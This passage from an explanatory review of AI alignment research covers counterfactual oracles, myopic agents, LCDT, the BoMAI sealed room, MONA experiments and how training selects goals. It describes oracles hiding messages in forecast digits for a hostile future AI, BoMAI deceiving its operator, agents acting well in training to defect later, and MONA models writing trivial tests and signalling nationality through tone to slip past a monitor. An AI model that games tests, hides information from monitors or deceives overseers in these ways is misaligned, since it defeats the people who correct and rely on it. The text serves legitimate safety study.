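Asking again after an erasure can have this effect even with a single model. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid it, because the oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read either reply. Suppose an erasure hides the forecast for company 20, and impatient managers get a forecast of 6 from another oracle and publish it. The profit is then 7.8, so the scorer trains the first oracle to answer 7.8. If the same model answers both times, each increase in its published forecast raises the profit it trains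 on, until both reach 10.5. Hudson and Treutlein expect people to be tempted to ask again, since they will want answers to all their questions and may not recognize a rephrased question as the same one. Answers to different but closely related questions may also reveal something about a hidden forecast.

### Imagining a world without oracles

An oracle could instead describe a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want answers, so they might build another oracle. The original oracle would have to predict that oracle's answer, which might depend on yet another oracle's answer, and so on. Hudson and Treutlein think this process could again end in a self-fulfilling forecast. Describing a world with no oracles at all would avoid this, but that world might be too different from ours for forecasts about it to be useful. Nobody can randomly send some questions to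 that world to collect training data, either.

A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post suggested instead imagining a world where oracles exist but it is practically a law of nature that nobody can read their answers. People there would have no reason to build another oracle. This world is closer to ours, but getting training data from it is just as hard.

Hudson and Treutlein also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler oracle took its place. If the simple oracle always forecast a profit of 5 for company 20, the real oracle would answer 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. This keeps the imagined world close to ours and stops the chain of predictions after one step. Developers could create training cases by occasionally publishing the simple oracle's forecast and hiding the real one's. But they would have to choose the simple oracle themselves, because a capable oracle that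 influenced the choice could use that influence to manipulate the outcome.

### Messages from a hostile AI

During an erasure, the episode stays open until the scorer knows the outcome. Dai warns that the oracle may foresee a hostile AI or government taking control of its reward. It might then give an answer that helps this future controller and harms the people who asked the question.

In a more elaborate version of this scenario, the hostile AI rewards oracles for bringing it into existence sooner. Suppose an oracle's answer contains hidden instructions that would lead readers to build the AI early. An erasure hides the answer, but the AI later arises anyway and gives the oracle full reward. The AI gains nothing in the world where it gives this reward, since nobody there read the instructions. It benefits only in the alternative world where there was no erasure. The AI must therefore be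 willing to give something up in one world for a gain in another. Not every AI would be, but the oracle only has to expect the reward for this to influence its answer.

With several oracles, the AI's arrival could move earlier in steps. If one oracle's message would bring it forward from June to May, an earlier oracle whose forecast runs to the end of May might expect a reward for bringing it forward to April. Such a chain only speeds up an AI that would have arisen anyway. Two oracles could also try to create a new AI, each hiding a design for one that would reward the other. But each would have to treat its own choice as settling what the other does, although neither can influence the other directly.

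An oracle could hide a message while giving up very little reward. Altering only the digits after the fifth decimal place of a profit forecast increases its expected squared error by less than 10⁻¹⁰, so even a tiny chance of a large reward could make this worthwhile. Developers could remove most of the room for messages by rounding forecasts to whole numbers, which combines the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs. They could also ask only about the next few minutes, leave gaps between forecast periods to break the chain, or shut down the oracle without reward if a takeover seemed imminent. All these scenarios require an oracle that looks for unusual ways to get reward, so they don't apply to one that just reports its best estimate.

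### Whether the oracle becomes consequence-blind

Random erasures settle whether the oracle's forecasts account for the effect of their own publication, which a fixed archive leaves open. If an oracle answered 10.5 for company 20 because that would be accurate once people had read it, the answer would score poorly whenever the system checked it, and training would push it towards 6.

But an oracle can answer 6 for different reasons. Hudson and Treutlein argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind, and that an oracle can describe an imaginary world while still choosing its answer for its effects in the real one. They compare this to asking a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows the fight is fictional but may choose an answer to impress friends.

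An oracle could understand the real world, including its own readers, but have the goal of answering questions about an imaginary one. Or it might not know that anyone reads its answers. Hudson and Treutlein think the first kind is much easier to train, and random erasures are one way to train it. They prefer the second kind because an AI that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep from causing harm. But developers would have to find and remove the AI's knowledge of itself, or keep that knowledge out of the training data. The AI might still work out what it is just from the fact that machines can make predictions.

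An oracle that understands its situation could have goals that extend beyond the current question. It might want to maximise its total accuracy, in which case it benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, or to minimise its total error, in which case it benefits when people stop asking. Either goal could lead it to distort an answer to influence what people ask next. Training would tend to correct large distortions, because they also lower the score during an erasure, but it would put much less pressure on small distortions or on a choice between answers that score equally well.

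An oracle's goal might be to give the forecast that looks most accurate now, or to have its forecast turn out right. These goals lead to the same behaviour unless the oracle gets a later chance to affect the outcome. Suppose an erasure hides its forecast of a company's profit, and people then ask the same model for business advice before the company reports its results. An oracle with the second goal could give advice that brings the profit closer to its forecast.

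Hudson and Treutlein also see reason for optimism, because training might produce a model that simply reports the probabilities it believes, without trying to maximise its score. Both kinds of model have to estimate the probabilities, but a score-maximiser also has to work out which report will score best. Under a proper scoring rule, this extra work brings no benefit in training, so the simpler model may be more likely to emerge. Unlike a score-maximiser, an honest reporter would have no preference between several accurate forecasts, so something else would have to determine which one it reports.

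They concluded in 2023 that full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knew how to design training to make it more likely. A commenter on the post objected that oracles would obviously care only about the question in front of them. One author replied that this was more likely than not, but that there was "no gradient pushing towards it" and no way to guarantee it or test for it.

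## Goals that end with the current step or episode

An oracle that cared only about the current question would have no reason to distort its answer to get easier questions later. Such myopia comes in degrees, because an agent can discount the future without ignoring it.

### Discounts and cut-offs

Reinforcement learning usually judges an action by its *return*, which adds up the rewards from that step onwards and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

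return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ the reward on the next one, and so on. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 10 at the next step values waiting at 10γ, so it takes the 1 whenever γ is below 0.1. With γ = 0.05, waiting is worth only 0.5, but the agent would still wait for a reward of 1,000, which is worth 50 to it. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic in the strict sense, because it ignores later rewards however large they are.

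The difference between a small γ and zero matters less if rewards have a ceiling. If the reward at each step is at most 1, all later rewards together are worth at most γ/(1 − γ), or about 0.053 when γ = 0.05. The agent would never give up more present reward than that for future reward.

Designers can also use a cut-off, so that the agent counts every reward until the current episode ends and none afterwards. The cut-off doesn't limit how carefully the agent plans before then. An agent with a million-step episode would also count as myopic by this definition, but that would be little reassurance when the episode is so long.

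Myopic training differs from myopic cognition. In myopic training, the algorithm adjusts each action using only the reward for that step. An agent has myopic cognition if it doesn't choose its present action for the sake of later reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) warns that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. Krueger and colleagues had already found a counterexample in the learner that kept cooperating with its future self even though its algorithm counted only immediate reward.

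### Why a short horizon might help

Gathering resources and deceiving people both mean giving something up now for a later benefit. An agent that buys more computers this week gets the benefit later. An AI that hides an unwanted goal during training gives up the chance to pursue it now, in the hope of pursuing it freely after release. An agent that puts no value on the future has no reason to do either, just as the agent with the shortest horizon in the interruption example had the least reason to risk trying to defend itself.

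Myopia also appeals to people who doubt that anyone can detect deception directly. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) gives the example of an AI painter that plagiarises. The AI can probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than its overseers can discover the copying. Deception is also hard to define precisely. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest ruling out planning ahead, which is broader and, they hope, easier to define.

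An agent with a short horizon can still be incompetent or have a bad goal. Xu and Hubinger describe an agent that tries to imitate people, sees somebody buying paperclips, and concludes that people acquire paperclips. It then starts turning the universe into paperclips. Myopia does stop such an agent from imitating people badly now to make its job easier later. Without myopia, the agent might give a person a simple plan because that person would be easier to imitate while carrying it out.

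### The button

Xu and Hubinger test these hopes by asking whether an agent would press a button that gives it a reward of 1 in the current episode and -10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward should press it. The designers want it to press, because an agent that refrains is giving up present reward for future reward, as a deceptive agent would. Xu and Hubinger found several ways an agent that doesn't care about the future might still refrain.

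One is *superrationality*, the idea that agents who reason alike should expect to choose alike. If every agent in the sequence presses, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If they all refrain, each gets 0. An agent can't change what its predecessor did. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, refraining looks better by 9, so it refrains for purely selfish reasons.

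Ordinary training probably discourages such cooperation between episodes. Redwood Research (2026) argues that an AI seeking reward on the current episode would sometimes give up some of that reward by cooperating, and that training would then remove the tendency. A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post made a similar argument, but only for training that includes situations of this kind and selects individual actions. Selection among whole agents, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training, could favour cooperation.

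Uncertainty about its position can have a similar effect on an agent. Suppose a press makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10, and the agent doesn't know what step it is on. If it puts more than a 10% chance on being one of those later agents, the expected loss exceeds the gain of 1, so it doesn't press. Xu and Hubinger also imagine two selfish players, Alice and Bob, who can each cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Now add a 50% chance that the game swaps their choices. A lone defector and a lone cooperator then both average 0.5, since each has an even chance of 2 or −1. Cooperating therefore brings Alice 1 instead of 0.5 if Bob cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. Similarly, an AI that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in both because a chance at the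 larger reward in deployment outweighs what it loses in training.

Training may not correct this. The commenter who expected superrational cooperation to disappear still worried about an AI that believes it is in a simulation run by some future power. During training, behaviour that would please this imagined power is also likely to earn reward, so there would be little or no pressure against the belief.

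In another problem, an agent chooses between two buttons. STOP gives it 1 point and ends the run, while DEFERENCE takes 1 point from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to have every reason to press STOP. But it might be a simulation that its predecessor is using to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE makes it more likely to exist. Philosophers call this a *counterfactual mugging*. The problem may arise even without a simulation, because the predecessor could just predict which button its successor would press. Xu and Hubinger worry that a deployed AI might defer to the values of its earlier versions for this reason.

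Knowing that an agent is myopic never establishes that it is safe, because any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. For example, an agent could be perfectly myopic and have the goal of not pressing the button. A goal such as "do well at training" would also be myopic and dangerous. Xu and Hubinger thought an agent was unlikely to acquire that goal in practice, because it is more complicated than most things developers would train for and they saw no series of small improvements that would lead to it.

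Most of these failures come from agents that are too clever about their choices, so Xu and Hubinger proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would defect against copies of itself, never wonder who it was, refuse counterfactual muggings and never turn itself into a cleverer kind of agent. Standard causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because an agent that follows it can expect to do better by rewriting itself.

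### An agent that thinks it influences nobody

LCDT, short for "lonely" causal decision theory, is an attempt to meet these requirements. The agent has a causal model in which some nodes are decisions, either its own or another agent's. Before it chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its current decision to any other decision, including its own future ones. It then treats those other decisions as responses to a fixed guess about what it will do.

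In the bank example, a forecast of q makes the chance of failure 0.05 + 0.9q, entirely through its effect on depositors' decisions. Suppose an LCDT forecaster's fixed guess is that it will announce 10%. It then expects depositors to react to 10% whatever it actually announces, so it calculates a 14% chance of failure and announces that. It sees no advantage in announcing 0 or 100%, because it doesn't expect depositors to respond to its actual announcement.

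Shimi and Hubinger also test LCDT on a simple model of deception. An agent passes through a training stage with an overseer and then a deployment stage without one, and can't tell which stage it is in. Defecting earns a reward of 1 in training and ends the run, while in deployment it earns 4. Cooperating earns nothing, but in training it moves the agent on to deployment. An agent that always defects gets 1. One that defects half the time expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.5, so an ordinary agent has a reason to cooperate some of the time to reach deployment. The LCDT agent assumes it can't affect the overseer, so it is indifferent between its actions in training. Because it still expects a reward for defecting in deployment, and can't tell the stages apart, it always defects. Its developers therefore discover the problem in training, while they can still correct it.

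LCDT has considerable drawbacks. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door or to tell anyone the answer to a question. LCDT also depends on a model that labels agents as agents. If the model represents a person as a mass of interacting cells with no decisions, LCDT cuts no causal links to that person, and the agent may deceive them as readily as any other planner would.

LCDT also doesn't really shorten the horizon. An LCDT agent can begin a long project if its fixed guess is that tomorrow it will continue whatever it starts today, and if the project doesn't require persuading other agents. For example, it could start building a paperclip factory with its own machinery. Designers could make it believe that it will never act again, but that would also rule out harmless long projects.

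### Far-sighted work from a short-sighted agent

Shimi and Hubinger expect LCDT agents to be useful mainly as imitators. The agents are meant to imitate *HCH*, an imaginary procedure in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. An agent that tries only to give the answer HCH would give is myopic in a different sense from an agent with γ = 0, because its goal concerns its own output and not what that output causes. This is close to an internal goal, although the agent's success also depends on facts about the person it imitates.

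Yudkowsky objected to this idea in the discussion of Evan Hubinger's post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Suppose people want an AI to design molecular machinery that has to work for days. The design has to bring about chosen effects far in the future, so whatever produces it has reasoned about them. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from doing this work, even if the parts of the system are short-sighted.

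Hubinger agreed that the system would reason about distant effects, but only to work out what HCH would write, not to bring those effects about. Another commenter replied that an accurate imitation of a deceptive planner would be deceptive, while an inaccurate one would probably lose the planning ability that made the planner worth imitating. Hubinger accepted that imitating something deceptive produces deception, and said that people should therefore imitate something that isn't deceptive. They couldn't run HCH itself because it is far too inefficient.

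Myopia would keep the imitator from adding a motive of its own, but the imitator would be only as safe as what it imitates. Edouard Harris illustrated this with Bob, a trustworthy man whom developers would like to copy into software and run a million times faster. They can't copy his brain, so they train a model on his answers. Myopia is meant to stop the copying from introducing deception that Bob didn't have. It doesn't add to Bob's intelligence, and Hubinger suspected that even HCH wouldn't be capable enough for the hardest tasks.

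### The sealed room

*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, takes a different approach. Their agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), is free to plan, and a physical barrier makes its horizon end before it can affect the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. An episode goes like this:

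1. The door locks. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1.
2. If the operator presses the button to leave, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
3. Only then does the door open. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which is final by the time its output can affect the outside world. A plan to take over the world would come too late to increase that reward.

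BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could learn the wrong thing. It might learn a version of the camera theory in which its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to prevent this by penalising theories that need a lot of memory. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, needing 20 extra cells divides a theory's starting weight by about a million. A theory in which the outside world affects this episode's reward has to model that world during the episode, whereas a theory without that effect can wait until the door opens, when memory use isn't penalised.

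They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who occasionally chooses its actions, provided the truth is among the theories it considers. They also prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world. This makes BoMAI an exception to the claim that capable agents seek power by default.

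The proof of the safety result assumes that every sufficiently accurate theory of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the truth does. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin: among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. The result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it sets no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before then, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) offers only an informal argument that BoMAI will be unambitious if it believes that no reward comes after the door opens. BoMAI should learn this early, since the mentor can demonstrate it. Also, no real computer could run BoMAI.

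However, the theorem does not protect the operator, who is inside the room. Suppose the operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has an incentive to say no, because the operator's leaving for hospital would end the episode and stop the reward. More generally, BoMAI gains by giving answers that convince the operator, and it would hypnotise the operator into typing 1 at every step if it could.

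Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter grant that BoMAI may deceive, but they don't count this as a dangerous failure, because people can notice it and try again. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the next team can be better informed and ask for the strongest argument against the new one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it gets full reward, but it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

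A critic of the design was less sure that trying again is safe. An operator might leave the room with persuasive, harmful beliefs and spread them, even though BoMAI was not trying to affect anything after the episode. Each time the designers block one form of persuasion and run the agent again, they give it another chance to find a worse one. Cohen answered that a catastrophe outside the room would be a surprising accident if nothing was aiming for it. This answer is reasonable for extinction but weaker for harmful beliefs, since an operator who sincerely believes something will usually repeat it.

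### Ngo's arguments against myopic training

BoMAI can plan within its episode, but an agent with γ = 0 can't be relied on to complete even a short project unless someone rewards the early steps, most of which achieve nothing by themselves. The usual solution is to reward steps with approval from a supervisor who looks further ahead, as in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting tests. In *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), Richard Ngo questioned whether this gains anything.

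Ngo showed that people can convert any scheme of approval into an ordinary reward. If M is the supervisor's approval for an action, let the reward be

R = M − γ × (the highest approval available at the next step)

A far-sighted agent adds to R the discounted value of what it can get next. This cancels the subtracted term and leaves M, so the agent ranks actions exactly as the myopic agent does. The two agents may also have to reason in similar ways, because if approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent trying to predict approval has to work out those consequences, whichever way its developers train it.

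Ngo also thought that myopic training would make the supervisor's job much harder. When an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the reply before giving any reward, and the algorithm will credit the email for it. A supervisor who has to approve the email straight away must guess how well it will work. Waiting to see the whole sequence of actions before approving each one would be easier, but it would bring back the original danger. If the sequence tricks the supervisor into thinking that the result is wonderful, the supervisor will approve every action in it.

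Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but defended such training because small mistakes in approval usually don't encourage catastrophic behaviour the way small mistakes in a reward can. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has a reason to take over the world to get more, but a supervisor who wants berries would still disapprove when the agent started the takeover. Ngo replied that a supervisor who can spot the takeover could also punish it in ordinary training. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would need approval for many separately judged steps. Ngo objected that the judgements aren't independent, because the supervisor is asking of each step whether it leads to the same attractive result.

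Much of this depends on how capable the supervisor is. Shah assumed a supervisor who, perhaps with AI assistance, is more capable than the agent. If the agent can foresee consequences that its supervisor can't, relying on approval either limits the agent or lets through plans that the supervisor doesn't understand.

### Testing approval with MONA

Shah was later the senior author of a Google DeepMind experiment on this question. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", compared two kinds of learner that received the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted each action using the whole episode's rewards, while the MONA method used only the reward for that step, which included the overseer's view of how useful the action would be later.

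In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the task, and then for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of them with the same answer every time, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. It also tried trivial tests, but its training did not reward it for making its own next step easier.

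Another test involved loans. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor checked the rewriting, and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model did better than it could have without using nationality, yet hardly ever set off the monitor, because it had learned to signal nationality through its tone. It wrote approvingly of the low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the nationalities on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not, and it scored about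 as well as a model that ignores nationality can.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the foresight was very noisy, they could find a horizon at which the agent did well and left the camera alone.

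These results support Shah on the practical question. With identical supervision, myopic training prevented cheating that ordinary training produced, without the overseer having to notice it. The results don't refute Ngo's conversion, because the ordinary learners received the approval without the subtraction that would have made the two methods equivalent.

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports Ngo's warning about waiting for results. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's opinion with the outcome when a frozen copy of the model finished the job. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy picked it up. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible before its results are known. Even a better forecaster could undermine this. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders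 might notice the hidden nationality and bet that the loan decision would score well, unintentionally getting the cheating approved.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user. A MONA agent has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, just as BoMAI has an incentive to mislead its operator. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge, which could be a severe restriction if the agent is much more capable than they are.

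The method reduces performance because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and correct cheating in them, but had in mind later systems that might learn to hide it. For example, an agent that makes money by sending malicious emails might learn under ordinary training to compress the code in them so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer.

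### How long is an episode?

A goal that ends with the episode is short-sighted only to the extent that the episode is short. Alex Mallen discusses this in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). Actions belong to the same episode when they share a reward, so an episode needn't match a single conversation or task. For example, if a model does some work and then gets a separate reward for checking it, the work and the checking belong to different episodes. But if developers reward many separate pieces of work according to one combined result, all of them belong to the same episode.

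A takeover can be the best way to get reward only if the episode contains enough actions to carry one out. A model that gets its reward after finishing one small training exercise probably couldn't disempower humanity first. A model that works on a project for days has far more opportunity, and one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode has even more. The model's belief about when the episode ends matters more than what the developers intended, and training may leave that belief unsettled.

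Counting a model's actions can also understate how far ahead its goals reach. Developers who want good long-term judgement have a reason to wait and see how an hour's work turned out before scoring it. The model then acts for only an hour, but it cares about everything that could change its score until the score is final, perhaps months later. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to acquire goals extending beyond the episode if its training episodes are long, or if they are short but aim at long-term results.

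Mallen suggests that a model might instead care about less than its whole episode. Training strengthens an action according to that action's return, so a model could come to want only a high return on its present action. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and a model has earned 3 on its first step and expects 5 on its second. It then finds that it can get 6 on the second step by erasing the earlier 3. A model that wants reward on the episode would leave the 3 alone, because erasing it would lower the total from 8 to 6, but a model that wants return on its present action would erase it, because 6 is more than 5.

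When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is standard for language models, the two kinds of model behave alike because every action's return is the final reward. Developers could therefore get the same work from either. Mallen thinks a model whose goal ends with the current step might be less able to take over, since no single action would be enough and one action gives it less opportunity to consider and arrange collusion with others. Mallen finds such a goal somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token (a fragment of text), though the model could rely on habits instead of reasoning afresh each time.

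MONA is one way to produce such a model, because the approval gives each action its own separate reward. Mallen suggests then reducing the approval to nearly zero in deployment, so that the model works towards the final reward like any other model. But this brings back part of the danger that MONA removes. When all actions share one reward, starting a takeover has a high return if the model is likely to finish it in later steps, and at those steps the model has the same reason to continue. The model's narrow concern would protect people only if the model could gain by abandoning the takeover at a later step, for example once one of its actions gave it control of the reward. Mallen takes little comfort from arguments that collusion would be difficult, because they are very fragile.

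## Which goals training selects for

BoMAI's inventors designed it to maximize only the current episode's reward. The developers of a large neural network choose what to reward, but they don't write the network's goals. Any goals it acquires are a by-product of training.

Training can respond only to what a model does, and very different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose developers train a coding agent on tasks with ten automatic tests each. Two of the tests for each task are wrong, so correct code fails them. The agent gets 1 point for each test its code passes, and a second model gives it up to 5 points for its summary of the work.

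| What the agent wants | Tests passed | Points for the summary | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intended | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The highest reward on the episode | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| To pass every test and to please whoever reads the summary | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Power in ten years' time, for which it must first get through training | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Three of these agents earn 15 on every task, so the rewards can't favour one of them over another. If the developers corrected the tests and made the ratings fair, all four would earn the same. They would still behave very differently if they found a way to set their own scores or take over the company's servers. Only the agent that wants reward for its own sake, a *reward-seeker*, has an internal goal. Its developers can't tell from its score that they have built a reward-seeker. Something besides reward must determine which agent training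 produces, and researchers disagree about what.

### Doors and red things

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished the objective training uses to choose between models from the objective a trained model uses to choose between actions. In the paper's example, an agent learns to get through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things both earn the full reward. If the doors are then blue and the maze contains other red objects, the door-seeker still finds the door, while the red-seeker goes to the red objects just as skilfully. An agent that wanted the reward itself would also head for the blue door, unless it found an easier way to get the reward.

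Evolution shows that this kind of mismatch can happen. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people don't generally care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a trained model as having an objective of its own only if the model searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a way to do that, but the cap itself doesn't search. A model that acts on learned habits without searching is closer to the bottle cap.

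*Inner alignment* is the problem of matching the model's objective to the training objective. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Proposals to give an AI goals about its own states mostly make outer alignment easier, since "get a high score" is simple to specify. They leave inner alignment as hard as before, because a model trained on a harmless objective may still learn a different one.

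### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems on power-seeking, thinks training usually won't produce reward-seekers. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The argument against expecting one goes roughly like this:

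1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are about the task, because that is what the model is dealing with.
3. Training therefore builds motives concerned with the task, or with things that go along with it.
4. When the model later learns where its reward comes from, it judges the option of seizing the reward by the motives it already has.

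In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for recognising trash, grabbing it and dropping it in. Eventually the robot understands the button well enough to predict that pressing it would strengthen its own tendency to press, and that a robot obsessed with the button would leave the trash lying around. If the robot wants the trash cleared away, it therefore has a reason not to press the button.

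Turner doubts that the robot would have thought "clearing trash will bring reward" from the start. If it had, training would have strengthened that thought. But nobody expects a robot working in a blue room to think "clearing trash will make the wall blue", and Turner sees no better reason to expect early thoughts about reward.

Turner also rejects the inference that agents selected for high reward will want reward. Evolution is a counterexample, and selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the door. Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they assume much more exploration than a real agent could survive. If these results applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

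The argument is convincing for the trash robot, which starts with no information about rewards. It is weaker for a language model trained on thousands of pages about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner acknowledged not having analysed how pretraining affects the argument, and that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. Finding out what scores well helps with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, whereas a trick for solving mazes doesn't help with sonnets. Cohen's agent, which must master one unfamiliar video game after another, is an extreme case of training on varied tasks.

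In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Designers have built some agents to plan for reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that AIXI is a guide to what training produces.

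If Turner is right, wireheading is less likely, but training is also less likely to produce the internal goals that people hope would make an AI safe. The trash robot has a goal about the world. Quintin Pope, who helped develop the argument, remarked that such an AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its values.

### Agents with a learned sense of what is good

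In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes starts from a similar point but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He considers agents that have a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good a plan is. The agent consults this estimate before it acts, and the reward function corrects the estimate only afterwards, based on the plan's result.

An agent's learned goals can differ from its reward function on anything the agent hasn't tried. Taking a highly addictive drug would be very rewarding, but many people avoid it, as Hibbard avoids methamphetamine. Some go further and change what rewards them, as when an alcoholic takes a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An agent that behaved like this would be hard for the programmer who wrote its reward function to predict or control.

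Every correction brings the value function closer to the reward function, including the reward function's mistakes. If the reward depends only on what people can observe, then a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to learn that breaking rules is good when nobody notices, since doing so has repeatedly been rewarded. Baum (2026) similarly argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when breaking a safety rule increases average reward, even after penalties, training can favour models that treat the rule as an obstacle.

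Developers could stop adjusting the agent's desires before those desires fit the reward function too closely. The agent would then keep whatever desires it had at that moment, and nobody could be sure how they would apply to new situations. Continued training would correct some mistakes, but a correction is useless if the agent has already copied itself to the internet or rewritten its reward function. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution.

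He does think the human brain uses a kind of reward that AI developers have mostly neglected. Suppose a person's brain produced an unpleasant signal only when a large spider was in view. The person would learn to close their eyes around spiders, much as the pixel robot deals with fences by holding up a blue screen. Real brains also produce the signal when the person *believes* a spider is nearby, so closing one's eyes doesn't help. A reward that responds to beliefs could therefore train an agent to care about spiders and not just about seeing them, though the reward system would have to detect those beliefs correctly.

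Byrnes is mainly concerned with a future kind of AI that learns the way the brain does. He thinks the argument about getting caught would apply equally to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

### A coding agent's causal graph

Turner and Byrnes ask how goals form. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, asks which goals would persist in an AI once formed. In his account, a goal has influence insofar as it changes what the AI does, and training increases that influence when the goal leads to rewarded behaviour. He uses goals to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network contains anything structured like a goal.

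Mallen's main example is a coding agent much like the one in the table, rewarded for passing tests and for a score from another model. He draws the causes and effects as a graph, whose central path is

actions → tests passed and score from the other model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

On the graph, a separate arrow leads from the test results to a reward figure in the log files, and that figure has no effect on training. To assess a goal, one finds it on the graph and asks whether an agent that pursued it well would also increase its own influence in deployment, the period when people use the AI for real work.

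| Goal | Does pursuing it keep the goal in the model? |
|---|---|
| Passing the tests | Only partly, because the other model's score also counts |
| High reward, or influence in deployment | Yes |
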